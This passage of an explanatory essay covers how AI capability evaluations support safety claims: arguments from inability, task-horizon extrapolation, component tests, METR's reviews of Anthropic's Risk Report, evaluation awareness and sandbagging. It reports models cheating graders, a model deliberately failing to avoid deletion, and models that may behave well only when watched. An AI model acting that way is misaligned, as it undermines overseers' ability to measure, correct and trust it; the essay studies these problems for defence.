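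Successes are stronger evidence than failures only if they are genuine. Two thirds of the weak agent's passes were false with the grader that passed 10% of bad migrations. In that case, a careful evaluator might reasonably give more weight to a well-investigated failure than to a recorded pass.

### Arguments that a model is too weak to be dangerous

Developers sometimes argue that a model is safe because it can't do some dangerous task. If that is true, nobody has to know whether the model would do it if it could. But the argument relies on the model's failures on tests, so it needs more careful testing than a claim that the model can do something.

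Evaluators have to draw out at least as much of the model's ability as a determined user, or the model itself, could later. If users will have better tools than the evaluators, or can try a thousand times, a few failures in a basic setup provide little reassurance. If anyone can download the model and train it further, the evaluators should also train it further before testing it.

The argument also needs a margin for improvement. Suppose a dangerous project would take a skilled person four months, or about 670 hours. If the best agent has a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours and horizons double every 3.6 months, agents will reach that length in about 21 months. It will take them a year from 71 hours and less than five months from 270 hours. All three starting points are METR's figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the apparent margin depends heavily on how evaluators count cheating. The real margin is shorter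 if a success rate well below 50% would be enough to cause harm.

Component tests can show which step blocks success. Suppose a project has three necessary steps, and the model succeeds at each of the first two 90% of the time but at the third only 1% of the time. It will complete about 0.8% of projects. If the next model succeeds at the third step half the time, it will complete about 40%. Evaluators who had only the whole-task score wouldn't know that a single step caused most of the failures, but component tests would let them track that step.

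This works only if nobody can avoid the step or get help with it. Koplow and colleagues' models, for example, got past the long hidden formulas once they could run code. A person or a stronger model might also do the step for the model. The developer therefore has to consider other routes to the same result and show that each includes a step the model can't do, even with help.

By 2026, evaluators were also running out of tasks that the best models failed. METR noted that Anthropic's February assessment of its models' research capabilities rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff members, because the models had saturated most of the company's tests of autonomy. In June, METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly find an upper bound on its capabilities, but couldn't establish one. METR still thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate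 frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It had seen Mythos 5 misread subtle instructions, choose poor measures of success and prioritize the wrong information. These weaknesses might keep the model from completing longer projects, but METR would need further tests to show this.

Mythos 5 was one of the main models in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. Part of the report covers misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. Anthropic argues, among other things, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the damage from some other kinds of misalignment. The first claim is an argument from inability, because a model that can't hide a harmful project is easier to stop. Anthropic acknowledges as a limitation that these capabilities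 may be stronger than it believes.

In their October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm had been low in July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on alignment training and safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was relatively lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing.

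If the conclusion that risk is low depends mainly on what models can't do, it becomes less secure as models become more capable. The October review therefore offers much less reassurance about Anthropic's next models than about its July models.

METR had far more access for a second review in November. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Developers set such a threshold below the level they consider dangerous to leave time to respond, so if the models had crossed it, Anthropic had less time than it thought.

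### Models that suspect a test

An argument from inability also assumes that the model tried. A model that recognises an evaluation may deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, reports that in AISI's tests Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified them 72% of the time and disclosed its awareness in 11% of interactions. Evaluators who looked only for open remarks about being tested would have thought that awareness was falling.

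AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. This doesn't mean it could tell tests from ordinary work. A model that can tell them apart may behave well only when it expects someone to check, while one that suspects a test everywhere may behave the same way in both.

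Evidence that models sandbag is limited. According to *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), an article by the law firm CMS, AISI's position at the end of 2025 was that models could sometimes underperform strategically when told to, but it had no evidence that they tried to do so spontaneously. IAPS describes a model that worked out the correct answers and then deliberately submitted a failing score to avoid deletion, although nobody had told it to protect itself. One case shows that sandbagging is possible but not how common it is. In its winter progress report, METR (2026) warned that capable models may moderate their performance on evaluations, and said it had improved its monitors for deliberate underperformance.

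A model that knows it is being tested can easily fail on purpose, but it can't fake a migration that the grader checks properly. Knowing about the test can also make passes less trustworthy if it leads the model to look for weaknesses in the grader. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol both cheated in the evaluation environment and reasoned about it.

Awareness of being tested is a bigger problem for tests of behaviour than for tests of capability. METR's (2026) main disagreement with Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 was that this awareness might have weakened the results of the company's alignment assessment.

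Component tests are probably easier for a model to recognise as tests than whole tasks are. A list of invented table names to sort looks like an exam question. A long migration on a realistic system may look more like ordinary work, though an isolated machine and unusually tidy instructions can still reveal that it is a test. A model can deliberately fail a component test with one plausible mistake. One serious mistake is also enough to fail a long task, and evaluators may find it hard to tell whether it was deliberate.

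Evaluators can look for sandbagging by comparing the two kinds of test. If an agent completes far more migrations than its stage scores predict, it may have held back in the stage tests, or it may have learned something useful during the migrations. This comparison would not detect a model that holds back consistently in both.

Further training is another way to check whether a model that fails is holding back. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. Training on a few good demonstrations was often enough to bring the ability back without the password. A model that still fails after such training is therefore less likely to be holding back. But the researchers had trained these models to hide the ability, and a model that learned to do so on its own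 might respond differently.
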